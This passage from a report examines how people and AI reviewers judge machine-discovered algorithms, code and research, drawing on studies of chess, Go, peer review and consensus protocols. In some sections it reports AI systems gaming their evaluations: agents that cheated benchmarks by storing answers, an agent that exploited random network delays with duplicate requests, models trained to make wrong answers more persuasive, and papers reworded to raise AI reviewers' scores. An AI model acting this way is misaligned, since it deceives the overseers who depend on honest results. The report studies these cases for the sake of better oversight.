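The explanations may have changed how people sorted, though not in the expected direction. Among people who learned combining first, those without explanations used merge sort in 2.5% of training problems and 10% of test problems. Those with explanations went from 0% to 2.5%, and moved more towards quick sort, another efficient method. Each of these groups had only 20 people, so the difference may be due to chance. The clearer lesson for someone explaining a discovered program is to teach the parts before the whole.

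The latest of these trials used language models to write the explanations. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025), in *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, asked people to choose the best first test for finding a fault in an electrical circuit. A good test splits the possible faults into equal halves. If it puts a fraction p of them on one side, the information it gives, in bits, is

H(p) = −p·log₂ p − (1 − p)·log₂(1 − p).

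With eight possible faults, a test that splits them four and four gives 1 bit of information, while one that splits them one and seven gives only 0.54 bits. Participants later applied the same strategy to blocked water pipes and to searching an ordered list.

The analysis included 144 people. Of these, 40 learned from examples alone, 62 also had explanations written by language models, and 42 had short explanations written by experts. The three groups did not differ significantly on any task.

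Three language models had rated the machine-written explanations highly, though two of the three had helped write them. On two earlier teaching tasks, the models preferred such explanations to the hand-made ones from previous studies. But some of the highest-rated explanations for the circuit task ignored the structure of the circuit, a serious error, and the researchers had to remove them by hand.

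Among the 56 people who did well on their first problem, the experts' short explanations improved performance on circuits, but the machine-written ones did not. The researchers think the machine-written explanations were too long for such a simple task. They looked at this subgroup only after the main comparison showed no effect, so a new experiment would have to confirm the result.

### Four grandmasters and AlphaZero

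The people in those trials were students or members of the public, but a discovered artifact usually goes to specialists. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) worked with four chess grandmasters, all current or former world champions. AlphaZero is a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. The researchers searched its neural network for patterns that distinguished its chosen plans from worse ones. They kept those that helped a weaker version of the program improve and were more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human games.

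They called these patterns concepts and turned them into puzzles. Each grandmaster first solved puzzles for three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's answers, and finally solved new puzzles for the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

In total, they solved 25% of the puzzles before seeing AlphaZero's answers and 47% afterwards. Performance rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

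One puzzle shows why such ideas are hard to find. A grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square in the centre. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further to provoke a black pawn into advancing, then retreated to the grandmaster's square. The pawn's advance weakens the black king's defences, so White can give up the queen a few moves later and still come out ahead. The same sacrifice would lose without the pawn move, yet the detour that provokes it seems to achieve nothing.

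With only four players and no comparison group, the study can't show that the grandmasters learned these particular concepts. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the puzzles may simply have prompted the players to look for stranger moves. They controlled for a similar effect in the weaker program by also training it on random positions from AlphaZero's games, which helped it less. A similar control would have been useful for the grandmasters. The paper also reports an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, but the counts above imply an error of at least 0.3, so the gain is less certain than reported.

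No other study in this area has tested such accomplished experts on machine knowledge that was new to them. But answers counted as correct only if they matched AlphaZero's, so the grandmasters got no credit for rejecting one of its ideas, which a reviewer has to be able to do.

### How Go players changed after AlphaGo

*Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023) analyses 5.8 million moves by professional Go players from 1950 to 2021. The researchers used a superhuman Go program to estimate each player's chance of winning after the move played and after the program's own choice. Players' decisions became significantly better after such programs appeared. They also made more moves that nobody had played before in the same situation, and these new moves became associated with better decisions.

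The timing is consistent with AI having improved people's play. According to *Computers and chess masters*, the quality of play was fairly stable until a strong free program came out in early 2017. It then rose by more than half a percentage point within a year and levelled off at about two percentage points above the old level in less than two years. Younger players improved considerably more than older ones.

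A natural experiment gives stronger evidence. Go players serving in the Korean army had no access to the new AI programs and did not improve significantly, while their peers with access did. Army life may have affected their training in other ways, but the difference is hard to explain unless AI played some part.

Scoring people by a program's preferences is reasonable here because the best programs are much stronger than any human. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* gives AlphaGo Zero, a later version of AlphaGo, a rating of 5,185 and reports that no human has exceeded 3,900. By the standard rating formula, a player rated 3,900 would win about one game in 1,600 against it.

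However, a better score can come from memory rather than understanding. A professional who memorises a program's opening scores better, and a move from it counts as new if no person has played it before. Human players have chosen the same moves as these programs much more often since 2017, and *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* suggests that they may be copying the programs.

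Go players can also become too deferential to machines. After losing 3–0 to AlphaGo Master in 2017, the world's top player, Ke Jie, said that "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go". A few months later, AlphaGo Master lost 89 of 100 games to AlphaGo Zero.

These studies show that experts can get over their first objections when they have a fast, reliable way to check. A Go player who doubts a program's move can try a reply and immediately see how the program responds. Someone reviewing a new training algorithm may have to wait weeks for a comparable test.

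### Research ideas before and after a trial

In 2024, Chenglei Si and colleagues at Stanford University recruited more than 100 researchers in language processing to write or review research proposals. The reviewers did not know which proposals came from an AI system, and they rated the AI's ideas as more novel than the human experts' ideas.

In a 2025 follow-up, 43 researchers each carried out a randomly assigned idea from either the AI system or the human experts. Each spent more than 100 hours on the work and wrote a short paper on the results, which other experts reviewed blind. Scores for novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall quality fell significantly more for the AI system's ideas than for the human ideas. The AI system's earlier lead disappeared, and the human ideas scored higher on several measures.

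The first reviewers had trusted the machine's ideas too much, at least relative to the human ones. A proposal can sound original even when a simple existing method works just as well, which becomes obvious once someone compares the two.

This is a good test of judgement before and after a trial, but a proposal is easier to oversell than a program that someone can run. The ideas also did not come from a search that had already scored them on a benchmark. The final verdicts were experts' ratings, which may be wrong too.

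### Code that passes its tests

Patches written by coding agents are closer to discovered artifacts, because they have already passed automatic tests. In 2026 the research organisation METR reported that it had shown 296 such patches, written by agents dating from mid-2024 to late 2025, to four maintainers of three open-source projects. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency in their decisions. Their reasons included poor code quality, damage to other parts of the program and failure to fix the original problem.

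METR measured the inconsistency by also showing the maintainers human-written patches that their projects had already accepted. The maintainers approved 68% of them. Some of the old patches may not meet today's standards, so some rejections may have been correct, but the figure suggests that careful specialists reject a lot of acceptable work.

These maintainers reviewed real code that they knew well. But the patches were mostly ordinary repairs, and nobody had selected them from thousands of candidates for an extreme score. The study also had no independent record of which patches were sound, so it can't show how often the maintainers trusted unsound ones.

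Jiaxin Wen and colleagues measured over-trust directly in 2024. They trained language models further on human approval, a common way of making chatbots more helpful. People then had three to ten minutes to judge whether an answer was right. The training made the models' wrong answers more convincing without making the models better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points for questions about a long text and 18 points for programming problems.

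In the earlier calculation, the reviewer accepted 30% of flawed results. If that rate rose by 18 percentage points, to 48%, the share of accepted results that are sound would fall from 56% to 45%.

Errors in the programs had become harder to spot because the code was less readable and passed the simple tests that people wrote for it while still failing on other inputs. The training had exploited human judgement much as a search exploits a faulty evaluator. If a search uses reviewers' verdicts to choose its next candidates, those reviewers are no longer an independent check.

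Ten minutes is very little time, and most participants could not run extensive tests, so a specialist with a week would catch more. But these were ordinary questions with known answers, and reviewers have much less to help them judge a counterintuitive discovery.

### Experiments that nobody has run

Gallego's study of GPU kernels already provides some of the material for a direct experiment. It produced 53 kernels that were faster on the measured settings, 16 of which failed on a held-out setting. Researchers could show all 53 to experienced GPU programmers, with the benchmark results but not the held-out ones, and ask which they would use. The programmers' answers would give the two acceptance rates needed to apply Bayes' rule, one for the kernels that failed and one for those that didn't.

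Sixteen flawed kernels are too few to estimate precisely how often reviewers accept flawed ones. If each received one verdict and reviewers accepted about 30%, the margin of error would be roughly 22 percentage points. Reducing it to 10 points would take about 80 flawed kernels. Showing the same 16 to more people would help less, because programmers are likely to miss the same flaws.

There also seems to be no experiment that separates reviewers' reactions to strangeness from their reactions to quality. It would need pairs of artifacts, one in a familiar style and one that looks strange, where both work equally well or both fail. If reviewers rejected the strange one more often in both kinds of pair, their suspicion would be making them reject good results without improving their accuracy.

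Explanations need a similar test, because a reviewer may receive a fluent but wrong account of why a program works. The teaching experiments gave people explanations that the researchers believed were correct. Ai and colleagues cite earlier work in which people relied too heavily on an intelligent system even when its explanations were inaccurate. To find out whether this happens with discovered algorithms, researchers could give two groups of reviewers the same flawed program, one with a wrong explanation and the other with none, and compare how often each group accepts it.

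## When there is more to review than people can read

Machine search and AI research systems can now produce results faster than specialists can study them. OpenAI posted its 722 mathematical manuscripts on a single day. Conferences are under similar pressure. *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (Verma, 2026) reports that the AI conference AAAI received nearly 29,000 papers for 2026, about twice as many as the year before. The conference tripled its programme committee to 28,000 people. Even a reviewer who reads a whole paper can miss many of its weaknesses. The survey *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites a trial in which researchers inserted eight weaknesses into a medical manuscript. The 221 reviewers found two on average, and 16% of them found none.

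### Deciding what to read

A reviewer with limited time has to consider how likely a flaw is after the automatic checks, how much damage it could do, and whether anyone could undo the damage. A rough estimate combines these:

loss avoided per hour of review = p · d · L / h,

where p is the chance that a flaw remains, d the chance that the reviewer would find it, L the loss if nobody does, and h the hours the review takes. If people can switch the result off, L is only the daily cost of the flaw times the days until they notice it. The numbers below are invented, with d at 50% throughout.

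| Result | p | L | h | Loss avoided per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPU kernel for an internal experiment | 20% | $1,000 | 10 | $10 |
| Scheduling rule that is easy to switch off | 10% | $40,000 | 4 | $500 |
| Chip circuit, after a complete logic check | 0.1% | $50 million | 40 | $625 |
| Encryption code, tested on random inputs | 5% | $10 million | 20 | $12,500 |

The encryption code comes first because nobody can take back leaked data. The circuit comes second because nobody can change it after manufacture, but the complete check makes it only slightly more urgent than the scheduling rule. The kernel comes last because reading it is worth the least, even though it is the most likely to be flawed.

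In practice, p is often a guess. Reviewers can improve the guess by thoroughly examining a few randomly chosen results that they would otherwise have skipped.

### AlphaEvolve's results at Google

Google's data centres assign each computing job to a machine. A machine can run out of memory while some of its processors are still idle, and those processors are then wasted. AlphaEvolve found a rule for choosing machines that reduces this waste. If a job would take a fraction c of a machine's free processors and a fraction m of its free memory, the machine's score is

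−(c + m + c/m + m/c),

and the job goes to the machine with the highest score. The last two terms are smallest when c = m, so the rule prefers machines where the job would use both resources in equal proportion.

Suppose a job needs 4 processors and 8 gigabytes of memory. Machine A has 8 processors and 16 gigabytes free, so c and m are both 0.5 and the score is −3. Machine B has 5 processors and 40 gigabytes free, so c is 0.8, m is 0.2 and the score is −5.25. The rule chooses A. Placing the job on B would have left 32 gigabytes of memory free but only one processor.

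The AlphaEvolve team reported in 2025 that the rule recovers 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources on average. The team had tested it in a simulator on recent workloads that the search had not used, and measurements after release agreed with the simulator. Google chose it over a rule from deep reinforcement learning because it performed better and engineers could read it, debug it and predict its behavior. For example, a reader can see from the formula that a job requesting no memory would cause a division by zero, so other code has to handle such jobs. The rule also can't do much harm, because it only ranks machines that other software has already found able to run the job.

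AlphaEvolve also removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in Google's TPU chips, and the chip's designers confirmed that the new circuit was correct. According to the 2025 paper, software used later in the design process independently found the same saving. A circuit like this can be checked completely because it has a fixed number of input bits. Two 8-bit inputs, for instance, have only 65,536 combinations. For larger circuits, engineers use software that proves the old and new logic equivalent without trying every case.

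In May 2026 Novikov and colleagues announced many more uses. They quoted Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, who called one circuit "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that Google built it into its next TPUs. They did not describe the circuit or how anyone had checked it.

Some of the other gains are easy to confirm. AlphaEvolve raised the rate at which a neural network found feasible solutions to a problem in running electricity grids from 14% to over 88%. Engineers can check each solution by substituting it into the grid's equations. AlphaEvolve also cut the amount of data that Google's Spanner database writes to storage per request by 20%, which engineers can keep measuring. A reported 5% improvement in predicting the risk of natural disasters is harder to confirm because disasters are rare. The announcement covers only successes, so it doesn't show how often AlphaEvolve's proposals fail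 review.

*Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* describes the review of the encryption code mentioned at the start of the report. An automated evaluator encrypted random inputs, ran each candidate on them, decrypted the outputs and compared them with the right answers. A programmer then reviewed only the best program before adding it to the library. Software that proved the new code equivalent to the old could reduce this work, but the researchers call that an unsolved problem.

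AlphaEvolve nearly halved a program's running time by removing a conversion to 8-bit integers. The change is safe because the values always lie between 0 and 255, and the number format already in use represents every whole number up to 256 exactly. It can't represent 257, so if someone later changed the settings and larger values appeared, the program would round them without warning. The reviewer has to notice that the change depends on this range, and should record that next to the code.

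### Kernels that nobody read

Luo and colleagues took the opposite approach with their GPU kernels, and people did not review or edit the code. They set the rules of the evaluation and redirected the agents when progress stalled. The agents could change only the kernel, not the benchmark, the data or the reference program. After some agents cheated by storing answers, the team added rules against such shortcuts to every agent's starting prompt. If a kernel stored results for a legitimate reason, the agent had to report separate times for first and repeated runs. The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude, and a plug-in for OpenAI's Codex was used for a second review of the kernels.

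Outsiders measured the speed of one of the kernels in a contest. The kernel computes a mixture-of-experts layer, which sends each token to a few specialised parts of a network. The team measured it at 1.97 times the speed of an established library's kernel, but in the official evaluation it was 1.71 times as fast. Different test conditions could explain the gap. The official figure is better to quote because the team did not produce it.

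Leaving a kernel unread is easier to defend than leaving encryption code unread. Users can compare a kernel's output with the reference program's at any time and switch back if they differ. Encryption code can give the right output and still reveal its key, for example through the time it takes. (Homomorphic encryption code is safer to start leaving unread, because the program works on data that stay encrypted.) But an unread kernel may contain a special case that no test has triggered, so its users need to keep checking it after release.

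### Releasing a result in stages

Engineers often start with a shadow run, in which the new program processes real requests alongside the old one but only the old program's answers are used. They then give the new program a small share of the real work and increase it if nothing goes wrong. They keep the old version ready so they can quickly restore it in a rollback.

Suppose a service receives a million requests a day, and a new kernel handles 1% of them for a day without a failure. If the kernel's true failure rate were p, the chance of 10,000 successes would be (1 − p)^10,000. This falls to 5% when p is about 0.03%, so higher failure rates are unlikely. At full scale, however, a rate of 0.03% would mean 300 failures a day. Ten days without a failure would lower this upper limit to about 30 failures a day.

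This calculation assumes that the first requests resemble later ones and that somebody would notice a failure. A kernel that returns plausible but wrong numbers won't trigger an alarm. Engineers can look for such errors by rerunning a random sample of requests with the reference program, but a sample of one in 1,000 will usually miss an error that happens only a few times a day.

A released program can also perform worse over time even if nobody changes it. Google's scheduling rule suits the jobs its data centres run now, and those jobs will change. Keeping a small group of machines on the old rule would show whether the 0.7% gain lasts.

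A rollback helps only if the harm stops when the program does. Restoring an old scheduling rule ends the waste caused by a bad new one, but restoring old encryption code doesn't protect data that have already leaked, and a manufactured chip can't go back to its previous design.

### AI reviewers

In 2024 OpenAI trained a model called CriticGPT to find mistakes in code written by ChatGPT. It learned from examples in which people had inserted bugs into the code and described them. CriticGPT caught more bugs than paid human reviewers did, but it also reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with it caught about as many bugs as it did alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones.

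Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, tested newer systems by planting 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The systems were nine configurations of general-purpose models and two commercial review tools. The best, GPT-5.5, caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. Together, the 11 systems caught 93, and the seven they all missed were omissions. In one paper, for example, Litvak had deleted the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures, and no system flagged that some might be unreported.

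GPT-5.5 caught 71 errors and made 512 comments in all. Litvak didn't check whether the other comments were right, and some may describe real problems in the original papers. At five minutes each, checking all 512 would take a person about 43 hours, or more than four hours per paper.

AI reviewers may also give too little weight to errors. *PaperAnchor* (2026) changed five numbers in a paper's text so that they contradicted the rest of the paper. More than 90% of AI reviews quoted at least one of the wrong numbers, but the scores hardly fell. The models may have copied the numbers into their summaries without noticing the contradictions. Either way, a search that tries to raise the review score would be penalized little for getting its numbers wrong.

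When an AI reviewer scores a search's candidates, the search may raise their scores by changing the wording. *Position*, a paper against automating peer review without rigorous evaluation, reports that having a language model rewrite a paper could significantly raise its scores from AI reviewers. An AI reviewer is therefore open to the same kind of exploit as any other evaluator.

King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, found that AI reviews beat human ones on every measure they could construct, even when the human reviews were unusually good and written by well-paid experts. Li (2026), in *Is AI review better than human review?*, objects that ChatGPT did some of the judging and that AI models produce similar judgements. Former editors also compared the reviews, but Li doubts that they had read the papers closely enough to judge scientific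 depth. He cites a survey at AAAI's 2026 conference, where authors preferred AI reviews in more categories than they preferred human ones. They said the AI reviews' main faults were weak big-picture judgement, nitpicking and excessive length.

AI review is most useful when a person can quickly confirm what it finds. Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026) describes a study in which GPT-6.1 Sol looked for counterexamples to the main theorems of mathematics papers. A reader can check a counterexample directly. About 6% of the 656 papers from January 2025 to July 2026 had a major error, compared with two of the 137 papers (1.5%) from the following two months. At the earlier rate, about eight of those 137 would have had one.

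The study's co-author Tim Gehrunger thinks authors probably now run such checks themselves and fix what they find. He also suggests that AI models helped write some of the newer papers, and that a model may have more trouble finding errors in an AI-generated argument. If so, the papers have improved less than it appears. The method also can't find a faulty proof of a true theorem, because a true theorem has no counterexample.

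*Early Discoveries of Algorithm II* (Kulkarni, 2026) describes a system in which AI reviewers criticise each proof and program before other agents revise them. The system found a mistake in a published proof about protecting private data and showed it with a counterexample of three items. Kulkarni says the reviewers greatly improve the proofs but can't guarantee that they are correct.

### Shared blind spots

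A panel of AI reviewers adds little if its members make the same mistakes. In *Second Opinions or Echoes?* (2026), Mueller and his co-authors tested panels of up to eight models from different families on 1,404 papers submitted to machine learning conferences. Individual models agreed with human reviewers' scores as well as other people did. But eight models together scored papers only as well as 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers, and they missed 33% to 47% of the weaknesses that people had named. The models' scoring errors were two to four times as correlated as those of human reviewers.

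A formula shows why correlation matters so much. If every pair of reviewers has errors with correlation ρ, the average of n scores is only as reliable as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent scores. With ρ = 0.3, eight reviewers count as 2.6, and even a thousand count as only 3.3.

Newsroom America's *The Cat Anomaly #20* (2026), a news article about the study, reports that after the models read each other's reviews, their scores moved closer together but no closer to people's scores. Nine models then acted as final judges. When they read AI reviews, all nine disagreed with the conference's decision on 11.2% of papers, compared with 5.8% when they read human reviews. Mueller and his co-authors tried six remedies, including more varied models and prompts that discouraged conformity. None restored independent judgement while improving the scores.

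The study measured agreement with people, who may be wrong. In its main count of omissions, the models got no credit for weaknesses that only they noticed. But models' errors are also correlated on questions with known answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Garg et al., 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them, so choosing a reviewing model from another company gives limited protection against shared errors.

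Litvak's results look more encouraging, since the best system caught 71 errors and the pool caught 93. The two studies combined the models' reviews differently. If a panel pools its lists of errors, only one model has to find a mistake, provided someone confirms it, but if the panel averages scores, the models that missed the mistake outweigh the one that found it. Human reviewers should therefore ask several models for specific problems rather than an overall verdict.

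Agreement among reviewers also can't show how much they have all missed. *Multi-Agent Screening* (2026) gives an invented example in which three AI reviewers pick 200 of 1,000 papers, and experts find 120 of those good. No expert has read the other 800. Among the good papers that the third reviewer skipped, the first and second both picked 6, and each picked another 30 that the other missed. The first therefore found 6 of the second's 36, or one in six. If the two made independent mistakes, the first would also have found one in six of the good papers that the second missed. The first found 30 of these, so there would be 180 in total, and all three reviewers would have missed the other 150. If the reviewers tend to miss the same papers, the number is higher. Experts could estimate it to within about 50 by reading 192 of the 800 papers, chosen at random.

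Reviewers' independence also depends on what each of them sees. *Designing AI-Augmented Peer Review* points out that two people who read the same AI report may repeat its mistakes and look into the same issues. Giving the report to only one of them can keep the other's investigation independent. Running the program on new inputs is an even more independent check, because the result doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the code.

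### Reading the logs

A reviewer can also look at evidence that the write-up leaves out. Suppose an AI system tries a method on twelve datasets and reports the five where it worked. Every sentence in the paper may be accurate, but only the log lists all twelve. In 2025 Ziming Luo, Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Nihar Shah studied AI systems that carry out research and write papers, looking at problems such as selective reporting, convenient choices of benchmark and test data leaking into training. They found that checkers detected these flaws much more reliably with the logs and code than with the paper alone.

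Logs could help with the omissions that every system in Litvak's test missed. Software can also use the logs to recalculate a paper's numbers, so finding a wrong number doesn't depend on an AI reviewer's score.

Search logs are not always too long for a person to read. *The End of Consensus Research?* (Burgelin, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2026) describes a 20-round search that processed 68 million tokens, of which the model wrote only 308,000. The rest was input, much of it the same context read repeatedly. A person could read the model's own text in about 15 hours, not counting the test results or the later work on a formal proof.

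### Protocols for distributed databases

Burgelin and colleagues were searching for a consensus protocol. A distributed database keeps copies of its data on several machines, and a consensus protocol is the set of rules those machines use to agree on the order of changes, even if some of them fail. Each test of a protocol covers only one order of events. Twenty messages in transit can arrive in about 2.4 × 10^18 orders, and a fault may appear in only a few of them.

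*Let the Barbarians In* (2025) argues that AI search suits research on the speed of computer systems because people can test candidates reliably and cheaply by running them. Such tests aren't enough for consensus protocols, since a fast protocol can still lose or contradict data in an untested case. Burgelin and colleagues therefore had their agents prove the winning protocol safe in Lean. To save resources, the agents proved only the final version, but the proof still took 91% of all the tokens. The whole process took about 24 hours and cost about $199.

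When half the requests were writes, the new protocol's average response time was 12.2% lower than that of the best existing protocol, although its slowest responses were slower. With 5% writes, the average was 33.3% lower.

Before accepting these gains, the researchers reviewed the code and found an exploit. The test network gave every message its own random delay. The agent had sent each request twice to the same machine and used whichever copy arrived first. If delays vary uniformly by up to 20 milliseconds in either direction, this saves 6.7 milliseconds on average. On a real network, messages sent together to the same place rarely overtake each other, so the saving would mostly disappear. A hidden test set could not expose the trick, because the hidden tests used the same kind of random delay. The researchers removed the trick before the final measurements.

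The Lean proof covers every order of events, but only in a mathematical model of the protocol. A human expert had to check that the model matched the 8,300 lines of working code. The proof also doesn't show that the database will ever respond, because it only rules out wrong answers, and a protocol that never responds would also pass. The researchers tested this separately by shutting machines down during use.

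The same methods revealed four previously unreported faults in protocols that people had published. Two were in a protocol called Bodega, and the agent's design had inherited one of them until the researchers removed it. The other fault in this pair shows how hard such errors are to see:

1. A client sets x to 1, but the confirmation is delayed.
2. A second client reads the 1 and changes x to 2.
3. The first client gives up waiting and sends its request again under a new number.
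4. The database treats this as a new request and sets x back to 1.

The second client's change has disappeared, although every machine agrees on the order of the requests. A test that only compared the copies of the data would not detect the loss.
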